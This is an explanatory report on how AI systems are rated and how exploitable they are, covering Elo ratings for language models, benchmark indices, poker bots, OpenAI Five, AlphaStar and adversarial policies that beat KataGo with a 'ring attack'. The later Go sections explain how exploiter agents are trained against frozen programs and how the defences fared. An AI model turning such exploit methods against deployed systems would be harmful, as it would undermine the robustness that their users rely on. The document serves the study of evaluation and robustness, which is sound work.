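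Gemini 1.5 Pro judged its own answers, so its first place is not good evidence that it was the best model, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The effect of the copies is more convincing, because the ranking changed while the judgements stayed the same. Before they added copies, the equilibrium and Elo rankings differed by only a place or two for most models, so Elo was not obviously wrong on the original prompts, though it was easy to manipulate.

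Ratings may also influence which skills developers work on. Liu and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly adding whichever new model would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skill most common among the prompts, while under equilibrium ratings they improved at a range of skills. The simulation assumes developers care only about the ranking, so it shows an incentive and does not measure how companies behave.

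There is less evidence of cycles among language models than of sensitivity to the choice of prompts. Tang, Wang and Jin found little sign of cycles in Chatbot Arena votes. Lanctot and colleagues used a repeated version of maximal lotteries to sort the 25 models on AgentBench into 17 levels. Each of the top six levels contained one model, which won more tasks than it lost against every model below it. ChatGLM and text-bison-001 shared the seventh level, and Lanctot and colleagues treat a shared level as a sign of a cycle. AgentBench has only eight tasks, so a different result on one of them could create or remove such a cycle.

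Some ratings compare language models directly with people. Codeforces, a programming contest website, gives human competitors Elo-type ratings, and researchers estimate a model's rating from the problems it solves. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports that the same model can get drastically different ratings depending on the order of its submissions, the difficulty of the chosen contests and chance variation in its answers. The paper recommends holding the first two constant and repeating the test several times. Until testers do this, a rating gap between a model and a human may partly reflect how the testers ran the test.

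### One number for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so the method links models through the benchmarks they share and estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. It uses item-response theory, which testers also use for exams. In the simplest form of that theory, the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty, using the same curve that Elo applies to the difference between two players' ratings, so a benchmark works like an opponent with its own rating.

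This lets people compare models from different years even if the older ones never took the newer tests. The models' estimated capability rises roughly in a straight line over time, although the method does not use their release dates. That is some evidence that the estimates track a real trend.

The numbers on the scale are still a convention. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. The paper uses Epoch's index to study how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best available. Two of its main results pointed in the same direction when it replaced that index with Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings or another company's index. Single-number scales can therefore agree on broad gaps between models even if they weight skills differently.

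A single rating doesn't show whether one model is better at mathematics and another at writing. We can measure how much it leaves out by comparing the actual scores with those predicted from overall skill and task difficulty. In the example with agents A, B and C and three tasks, skill and difficulty together explain less than 4 percent of the variation in scores. The rest comes from which agent suits which task, so the averages of 86, 85 and 84 are almost no help in predicting how each agent will do on a particular task.

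That example is deliberately extreme, and a pool that spans many years should look very different, because old models tend to be worse than new ones at nearly everything. How much of the variation in scores one number explains also depends on the pool. Suppose that, after allowing for task difficulty, models' general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and their strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks have a standard deviation of 3. General ability then explains 100/109, or about 92 percent, of the remaining variation. If we keep only the leading models, and the standard deviation of their general ability is just 2 points, it explains 4/13, or about 31 percent. An index that describes a decade of progress well can therefore be a poor guide to which of today's best models to use for a given task.

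People are harder to place on such a scale because its fixed points are two language models. They would have to take the same benchmarks, and few individuals could do well on all of them. A chemist who codes badly would score high on a pool of chemistry questions and low on a pool of programming tasks. A team of specialists might outscore every individual on both, so the human level would also depend on whether "human" meant one person or a team.

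## Average strength and worst-case strength

A player's exploitability depends on how it does against the opponent most effective against it, whether or not that opponent is in the pool. Giving the opponents in the pool different weights cannot reveal a weakness that none of them exploits.

### Defining exploitability

Take a player with a fixed strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines the strategy's exploitability, in effect, as

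(the highest expected score any opponent can get against it) − (the value of the game to that opponent)

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, the lowest possible. In rock-paper-scissors the value is one half. Someone who always throws rock has an exploitability of 0.5, because paper scores 1 every time. Someone who throws rock 40 percent of the time and the other two 30 percent each has an exploitability of 0.05, because the best response, always throwing paper, averages 0.55.

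In games where the two sides differ, such as White and Black in chess, researchers usually average over both. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) shows that this removes the need to know the value of the game, because its values for the two sides are opposite and cancel out.

Exploitability is a crude measure in chess and Go. A program that always plays the same moves and loses to one brilliant line is as exploitable as one that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also considering how much training an opponent needs to find a way to win.

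### How little a rating registers

Suppose a program scores 99 percent against each of 1,000 equally rated opponents and plays them all equally often. Elo's formula puts it about 798 points above them. Then one opponent finds a weakness and starts beating the program 95 percent of the time. If the opponents' ratings stay the same, the program's average score falls from 99 to 98.9 percent and its lead falls to about 782 points. Based on the ratings, that opponent would still have a 1 percent chance of winning the next game. About 87 of the 1,000 opponents would have to learn the method before the program's rating fell by 400 points.

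The program's lead depends more on the schedule than on the weakness. If the successful opponent played half of all the program's games, the lead would shrink to 14 points. Nash averaging, the equilibrium weighting described earlier, would remove the lead entirely if the 1,000 opponents were all level with one another, because it would put about 61 percent of the weight on the successful one.

The program's exploitability does not depend on any of this. If the game is worth one half on average, the exploitability is at least 0.45, and it was at least that high before anyone found the method.

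### Exact values and lower bounds

Once one player's strategy is fixed, that player's choices can be treated as chance events, like rolls of a die, so finding a best response becomes a single-player problem. A computer can solve it by backward induction, choosing the action with the highest average result at each point. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses linear programming to get exact values in this way, and warns that tests against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle programs.

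An exact calculation of worst-case strength has to cover the whole game. Timbers and colleagues needed 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards. The calculation is barely manageable for heads-up limit hold'em, two-player poker with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points. Nobody can do it for the no-limit version, which has about 10^160, or for Go, which has about 10^170.

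In large games, researchers look for a good response instead of the best one. They either search for strong replies during play or train a new program against a frozen copy of the old one. Whatever the resulting opponent wins is a lower bound on exploitability, because a best response would win at least as much. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses exact best responses in small, randomly generated games and trained opponents in video games.

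*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes opponents trained to exploit Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. They won about 1.0 units per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly became harder to exploit by this method, but opponents trained by a different method might win more than 0.25.

### Poker programs that did worse than folding

The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked programs by having them play one another. In 2016, the top three programs at no-limit hold'em were nearly equal. Slumbot, the runner-up, lost 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the winner, Baby Tartanian8. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand.) Act1 came third, losing an average of 17 thousandths per hand to the other two.

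Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested Slumbot, Act1 and two older entries against an opponent that knew their strategies. It could not see their cards, but after every action it updated the probability of each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. It then chose its own action by looking one step ahead, as if nobody would bet again afterwards. Even this simple method won enormous amounts:

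| Strategy | Largest measured loss per hand, in thousandths of a big blind |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, putting in a whole big blind on one hand and half of one on the next. Against this opponent, every program lost at least four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. Lisý and Bowling could not test the winner, but they expected it to be highly exploitable too.

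Much of the loss came from grouping similar hands and playing them identically, which the programs did to make the game small enough to solve. An opponent that distinguished the hands could profit. The leading competitors all grouped hands, which may be why their matches did not expose the weakness.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had planned for only a few bet sizes. When the opponent they built to exploit it used the same few sizes, the opponent lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a true best response with those sizes would have won 90. When the opponent could use more than 50 bet sizes, it won 2,403. The first test alone would have made the program look very hard to exploit.

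### Unexploitable players with different ratings

A player can also be impossible to exploit yet have a mediocre rating. Suppose that chess is a draw with correct play, and imagine two perfect players who never make a move that worsens their theoretical result. The first chooses the safe move that a human is most likely to answer badly. The second offers a draw at once and accepts every draw it is offered. If the human plays on, it picks the safe moves that give the human the fewest chances to go wrong.

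Neither player can be exploited, and they draw with each other. Suppose both join a pool of people rated 1500 who are willing to accept a draw. If the first player scores 99.9 percent and the second draws every game, the first will be rated about 2700 and the second 1500. If the second player moves to a tournament of grandmasters rated 2700 and draws every game, its rating will climb to 2700 even though it plays the same way. An unexploitable player scores at least half over both colours, so its results justify a rating at least equal to the average of its opponents, but not necessarily a higher one.

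Timbers and colleagues measured a milder case in Leduc poker. They matched a program very close to equilibrium against one that had learned by trial and error and was slightly more exploitable than random play. The near-equilibrium program won, but only about 30 percent as much as a best response would have, because it could not adjust to its opponent.

One compromise between the two aims is the restricted Nash response, which uses a model of how the opponent is likely to play. It solves an altered game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and otherwise plays freely. Setting p to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives a best response to the model. In between, raising p generally increases winnings against the expected opponent but risks larger losses against other opponents.

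Chess programs that give odds show the same difference in practice. LeelaPieceOdds, a version of Leela Chess Zero, starts its games without one or more pieces. With a whole piece missing, the starting position is almost certainly lost against correct play, so every move is equally bad in theory, and an ordinary program that assumes a near-perfect opponent has little basis for choosing among them. The odds version chooses moves that lead to complicated positions where people tend to err, and it often beats strong human players in fast games. Another top program would beat it easily from the same positions. These games suggest that the best moves for beating people can differ from the best moves against a perfect opponent, although they are not a controlled experiment.

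### OpenAI Five and the team that won ten games

In April 2019 OpenAI Five became the first program to beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between teams of five. OpenAI (2019) knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one program, so it let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days to see whether such strategies could also beat the new program.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that the program won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. That figure includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, often because they were losing. Without those games, the program had 4,075 wins and 42 losses, a win rate of 99.0 percent.

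Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, one of these teams won ten games, nearly a quarter of the total. The other 28 won 32 between them, so at least 24 teams won exactly once.

According to ONE Esports, the team with ten wins used a method of avoiding large fights, attacking buildings along separate paths across the map, and escaping by becoming invisible, which the program handled badly. They could keep doing this because OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains, so every team met the same opponent in every game.

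One team found a method that worked repeatedly and won ten games, which is not visible in the program's 99.4 percent win rate. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said afterwards that nobody had found the easy exploits that afflict hand-written game programs, a fair description of most teams' experience. OpenAI had already announced that it was retiring the program from competition. It later trained a second version from scratch, which beat the first in more than 98 percent of games. That result is against a single opponent, so it cannot show whether the ten-win method would still have worked.

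### Training against exploiters

DeepMind tried to remove such weaknesses from AlphaStar during training. In December 2018 the program won all ten games against two professional StarCraft II players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. The next month MaNa beat a different version in a live match. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that MaNa exploited the program's blatant failure to manage its units. But this version had trained for only half as long and, unlike the earlier ones, could see only part of the map at a time. Korzekwa suspects that these handicaps explain most of the loss, so the match is weak evidence that the earlier versions shared the flaw.

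In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe how DeepMind trained the final version of AlphaStar. The main agents learned to beat everyone in a growing league. Main exploiters played only to beat the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. Rock Paper Shotgun reports that AlphaStar learned to plug a gap in its defensive wall with a single unit, a habit that Vinyals attributed especially to the exploiters.

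The main agents also played their most difficult opponents most often. An opponent that the agent beats with probability x gets a weight of (1 − x)^p, where p is positive. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats 40 percent of the time appears 36 times as often as one it beats 90 percent of the time. Vinyals and colleagues chose this rule because maximising the average win rate can produce strategies that are easy to exploit.

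A smaller experiment compared training purely by self-play with a mix of self-play and games against difficult past opponents. The ratings were almost the same, at 1519 and 1540. The experiment also measured each agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against. Averaged over training, this was 46 percent for pure self-play and about 70 percent for the mix. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1824, so in this case looking for the hardest opponent also improved results against ordinary ones.

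The exploiters beat the main agents less often as training went on, but the main agents may still have had weaknesses that those exploiters did not expose. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on the game's official server. It played anonymously, for only 30 games with each of the game's three races, so its opponents had almost no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this test does not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. MaNa, quoted in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

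### An exploiter for a copy of AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, trained an exploiter against their own copy of AlphaZero, the company's program for chess and Go. The Go version won every game against two established programs, Pachi and GNU Go, even without looking ahead, but the exploiter learned to beat it. In a later version of the work, from 2022, the exploiter won about 90 percent of games when the copy did not search ahead and 65 percent when it searched 800 positions per move. More search made the weakness harder to find and to exploit reliably, but did not remove it.

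The exploiter won through a quirk of scoring. It kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed. The copy predicted a certain win, but under the computer's rules it had lost. Human players would have removed the dead stones first and counted the game as a win for the copy. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the copy had seen such positions only early in its training and had since lost the ability to predict their outcomes. The exploit was valid under the rules both programs used, but it is little evidence of how the copy would have done against a person.

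In chess, the exploiter beat a version of the copy that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not versions that had trained for 100,000 or more. Its failure does not show that the later versions had no weaknesses. Without search, their neural network could not beat Stockfish at its lowest setting, and even with search, they lost to stronger settings. The exploiter probably failed against them because it started from random play and never won a game to learn from.

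### Are human champions exploitable too?

No human plays an equilibrium strategy in chess, Go or poker, so every champion is exploitable in the formal sense. It may therefore seem unfair to hold exploitability against a program. Whether it is unfair depends on how opponents found the weakness, and the cases above differ a great deal in this respect:

| Player | What opponents could use | Practice | Did the player adapt? |
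|---|---|---|---|
| Poker programs | The exact probability of every action | None, only calculation during play | No |
| Copy of AlphaZero | The network's move preferences | About a day on 68 specialised chips | No |
| OpenAI Five | Ordinary games | Up to four days | No |
| AlphaStar in training | Games, including the other side's view | 44 days, with thousands of games at once | Yes |
| A human champion | Published games | Usually a few games | Yes |

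Nobody has ever had the kind of access to a person that Lisý and Bowling had to the poker programs. A challenger who could erase a chess champion's memory of each game could try one line after another until something worked, then keep repeating it. Champions would look far more exploitable under those conditions. So when an exploiter needs a program's internal probabilities or millions of practice games, its success does not show that the program is more fragile than a human champion.

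The objection is much weaker when people find the method by playing ordinary games, as the team with ten wins did. Korzekwa argues that the best StarCraft players have too few obvious flaws to be beaten this way regularly, and that nobody wins professional matches by repeatedly inducing the same blunder. Champions also notice when they keep losing in the same way, and adapt. This ability is part of their strength, and a program with its learning switched off lacks it. Its developers can retrain it, but the retrained program is a different player and needs testing again.

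A fairer test would give strong people many games against one frozen program. A test in the strategy game Generals.io comes close. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, put a single saved version of their program on the game's public ladder for two months. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5 percent of its 1,147 rated games. Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, played it 256 times and won 67, or 26 percent. The other of the two top-rated humans won 18 of 50 games.

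These records are better evidence of robustness than AlphaStar's few anonymous games, because an expert had hundreds of attempts against an opponent that could not adapt. But a total of 67 wins could include a late run of successes after Mithraaaa found a method, so the order of the results matters. Straka and colleagues base their claim of superhuman play on the standings, recalculated ratings, the program's overall record and its matches against top humans and older programs. A program trained specifically to beat theirs might do much better than Mithraaaa. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that opponents trained this way in Go won more than 97 percent of their games against the superhuman program KataGo, using a method that human experts could then learn.

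## Go: a superhuman program with a weakness humans can exploit

KataGo is a free Go program that many professionals use for practice and analysis. In 2022 it was the strongest Go program available to the public. Wang and colleagues attacked it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and if it had a serious weakness, other programs probably did too.

### Training an opponent for one program

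Wang and colleagues' adversary played by the normal rules of Go, but it could also run KataGo's neural network on any position to see which moves the network rated highest. KataGo stayed frozen, so it never learned from its losses.

KataGo had learned Go by playing against itself. The adversary learned by playing against KataGo, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. Because the adversary started from random play, Wang and colleagues first matched it with an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games. Later they increased KataGo's *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before choosing a move.

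The adversary first exploited a scoring quirk much like the one Timbers and colleagues' exploiter used against AlphaZero. It tricked KataGo into passing when the computer's rules, unlike human custom, gave the adversary more points. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) reports that some Go players dismissed the result for this reason. The trick also stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

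They repeated the training against the repaired program, and this time the adversary found a flaw in how KataGo judges positions. The new adversary also beat the original, unrepaired KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 percent |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 percent |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 percent |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 percent |

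The last row is based on 50 games, so the true figure could be from about 58 to 84 percent. Still, ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow to be a practical defence. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions it had misplayed with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single V100, a data-centre chip. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took 15,900 days or more on the same measure, so the adversary used at most about 14 percent as much computation. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) raises the KataGo estimate to about 21,700 days, which lowers the figure to 10 percent. An earlier version of the adversary, with about half the training, won 94 percent of its games against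 KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, so strong players constantly watch for groups that are running short.

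In a typical game, the adversary plays poorly from the start, and KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10. The adversary then leaves a small, apparently dead group in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring, for instance by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent until shortly before the adversary captures the ring, often until the very last move.

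The researchers call this a "cyclic" attack because of the shape of the stones. This report uses the name "ring attack" to avoid confusion with cycles of players.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation in a 2023 discussion of the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. It could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own liberties. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree. In a ring, the total can return to where it started and include the same liberties again, so a group with six liberties might seem to have twelve or more.

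Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this explanation was broadly right. It fits the fact that KataGo usually judges a position correctly once someone edits the board to break the ring, even if the tactical situation stays the same. Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they changed the colour of a single stone. Wu also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training rarely rewarded a more complicated way of counting.

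### A cycle from novices to a superhuman program

The adversary is very bad at ordinary Go. *Human games* describes how Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice, beat it convincingly. The team also put it on the Go server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices can beat the adversary.

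When the adversary played people, it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo's. A better model of human play might have helped, but Wang and colleagues doubt that the adversary would have won many more games.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates KataGo's strength indirectly, comparing it through a chain of other results with ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. This gave KataGo a rating of about 4500 with 512 simulated continuations per move, when the best human had 3845. The calculation assumes that rating differences add up along the chain, but the results of the paper's own adversary violate that assumption.

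By similar estimates, GNU Go, an older program several grades stronger than the adversary, is about 2,000 points below the former champion Lee Sedol. That puts the adversary at least 2,500 points below KataGo. Elo's formula would give the adversary less than one chance in a million of winning a game, yet it wins 97 percent of its games against KataGo. This cycle spans most of the human range and extends above it, whereas the cycles in human records mostly involve players or teams of similar strength.

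### Winning without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the ring attack without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program on KGS at the time. JBXKata005 was a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

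In Go, the weaker player can receive a handicap of extra stones placed before the game begins. Pelrine gave JBXKata005 three, five and nine stones and won every time. Wang and colleagues say that a professional with nine extra stones would be virtually certain to beat any opponent, human or computer.

Other people have since used the method against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, including the Go teacher Nick Sibicky, who demonstrated it in a video in April 2023. The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. The adversary plays at a novice level, but one of the researchers pointed out that a person who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250 in the world.

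These wins started an argument about the word "superhuman". *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes its title from the view that a program is not superhuman if strong people can beat it. One commenter objected that the people used a strategy that a computer had found through extensive training. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had started saying "typically superhuman". Wu prefers to call the programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

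### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for about 1,150 chip-days. After that, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent of 40 games when it used 100,000.

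Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, then tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which had by then been running for over a year. For the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in nine rounds, so that KataGo learned to resist each attack before the adversary looked for the next. For the third, they built a program that used a transformer, a network in which distant points can exchange information directly, to test whether convolution caused the problem.

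The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each defence. The "training share" is the computing used to train the adversary and any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the computing used to train its target.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Training share | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13 percent | 65 percent |
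| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13 percent | 27 percent |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9 percent | 75 percent |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9 percent | 56 percent |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 26 percent | 59 percent |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 26 percent | 42 percent |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 467 percent | 78 percent |

All these adversaries used ring attacks. The transformer's figure of 467 percent is high because the program itself had trained only briefly and the adversary had inherited most of its training from the original adversary. The adversary's additional training took about 410 chip-days, compared with 563 for the program. The transformer program was also weaker than KataGo, although it won two of three games against professionals.

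One new adversary exploited a different weakness, winning 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo apparently played as if it could capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented this. Wu examined the network's predictions and found that they did not account for the rule in these positions, probably because the rule almost never matters in ordinary games. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

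After the nine-round defence, KataGo usually lost only a few percent of games to each adversary it had trained against, but it had not learned a general way to judge rings. A new adversary with 5 percent as much training as KataGo's defence won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but 4 percent at 4,096 visits.

The same defence made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66 percent of games against the defended version. The results therefore contain a cycle among programs alone, in which the original KataGo beats the defended version, the defended version beats the original adversary, and the original adversary beats the original KataGo.

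In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work, Wu explained why fixing KataGo's handling of one kind of ring does not fix the others. Rings differ in size, how much space they enclose, whether the group inside can survive, and how many liberties each side has, so the number of combinations is enormous. KataGo learns ordinary fights well because they occur constantly in its training games, but rings are too rare for it to learn them equally well. An adversary needs only one kind that KataGo misjudges. The transformer results suggest that convolution is not the whole cause, but they are consistent with this part of Wu's explanation.

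Tseng and colleagues report that even amateurs can defend against these attacks nearly every time, usually by capturing the group inside the ring. The attacks have become harder to carry out. Pelrine reproduced several of them against the defended programs, but *Adversarial policies in Go* says one technique is difficult for people to learn and requires more precision as the program searches more.

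### KataGo since 2024

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. That month, the KataGo project also released the first of a series of larger networks that it expected to be much stronger. In summer 2026 the project released transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they analyse games better and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

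It is unclear how well these networks handle rings. They are much stronger than the transformer program that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so they may not share its weakness, but using a transformer is evidently not enough to remove the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports progress with ResTNet, a network that combines both designs and recognises rings better. Tseng and colleagues describe an earlier version of that work as more robust but still vulnerable. Better results on known ring positions would not show how well a program would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

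### The match of July 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul while receiving two extra stones in every game. The event marked ten years since AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

| Game | Date | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 2 | 19 July | 299 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

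Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30-second overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), could not calculate while Shin was thinking. The only available description of the hardware is in DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a brief that the site labels as machine-written, which lists four RTX 3090 graphics cards. At the speed Wang and colleagues give for consumer hardware, one card might manage up to about 55,000 visits in 20 seconds. The network in the match may have run at a different speed, but KataGo probably used well over 128 visits per move, the level above which Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version is stronger than the best humans.

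Shin lost the first game badly after an early move he had not expected (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*). In game 2 he chose the flying dagger, a complicated corner sequence that once gave many Go programs trouble. Programmers have since dealt with that weakness, but according to 羊城晚报, Shin chose the sequence because it is long and well studied, so it fills much of the board and leaves KataGo less room to catch up.

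The two stones gave Shin a starting lead of about 17 or 18 points. He won game 2 by 4.5 points and game 3 by 11.5, so KataGo reduced his lead even in the games it lost. That reduction may exaggerate how much better KataGo played, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety.

There is no sign that Shin used the ring attack. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes the final game as a calm contest for territory, in keeping with Shin's plan to avoid fights and protect his lead. In a ring attack, by contrast, the attacker falls far behind and then captures a huge group. DoNews reports that Shin killed a large white group in game 2, but its brief does not describe a ring, and 羊城晚报 attributes the win to defence and accurate play at the end.

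Some headlines made the result sound like a win on equal terms. 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) said Shin was the first human to break through KataGo's wall and mentioned the two stones only in the summary. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* left the handicap out of its headline and its opening, which called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had beaten it without a handicap years earlier. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) more precisely called Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official match while receiving two stones.

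The result was still a surprise. 观察者网 cites Korean reports that KataGo had overwhelmed other professionals at the same handicap, and that few people in the Go world had expected Shin to win more than one game. But three games is a small sample, and a player with only a 25 percent chance of winning each game would win at least two of three about 16 percent of the time.

### Nine stones given and two received

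Pelrine, a strong amateur, gave KataGo nine stones and won, while Shin, the world's top player, received two and lost one game in three. Nobody thinks Pelrine is the better player, so this difference of about eleven stones must come mainly from how they played. Pelrine used a method for making KataGo misjudge a position, while Shin tried to outplay it at ordinary Go.

They also faced different programs. Pelrine played a KataGo from when the ring attack was new. By 2026 KataGo had trained on ring positions for more than three years and had stronger networks, so Pelrine might not be able to give it nine stones today. Shin's match also doesn't show how a professional who had practised the newer ring attacks would do against KataGo without a handicap.

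The contrast does show that what a handicap measures depends on both the player and the method. Shin's result suggests that two stones were enough to make KataGo beatable for the best human playing ordinary Go, at least at 20 seconds per move. Pelrine's results show that nine stones were not enough to protect an earlier KataGo from a particular attack. Adding up stones cannot convert one handicap into the other, just as Elo ratings cannot predict the adversary's games against KataGo.

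### Does KataGo refute the spinning top?

The spinning-top hypothesis is that cycles become rarer as play approaches perfection. According to Wang and colleagues, this implies that comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, and they argue that their adversary is a clear counterexample.

It rules out separate layers with no cycles between them, because the 2022 version of KataGo, professionals and novices who can beat the adversary would all have to be in the same layer. But Czarnecki and colleagues presented such layers only as an idealisation.

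The Nash clusters that "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" uses for real games can hide this kind of cycle. Suppose that KataGo beats a professional 99 percent of the time, the adversary beats KataGo 97 percent of the time, and the professional always beats the adversary. Add an amateur who always beats the adversary and always loses to the other two. In the Nash equilibrium, KataGo, the professional and the adversary each get about a third of the weight, and the amateur gets none. The top cluster therefore includes the adversary, a novice-level program, but not the amateur who always beats it. Because that cluster has only three members, it would still look like the narrow tip of a spinning top.

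Czarnecki and colleagues' sample of search programs was also very unlikely to include an opponent built to exploit one specific program. A pool of strategies can look like a spinning top because nobody has searched for the strategies that would not fit that shape.

One defence of the hypothesis is that KataGo is still far from perfect play, since its rating keeps rising with more search and newer networks have improved on the 2022 version. A cycle that includes KataGo may therefore lie well below the narrow tip of the spinning top. But if a program well above the best humans can still be in the wide part, the hypothesis gives little reason to trust a single rating when comparing that program with people.

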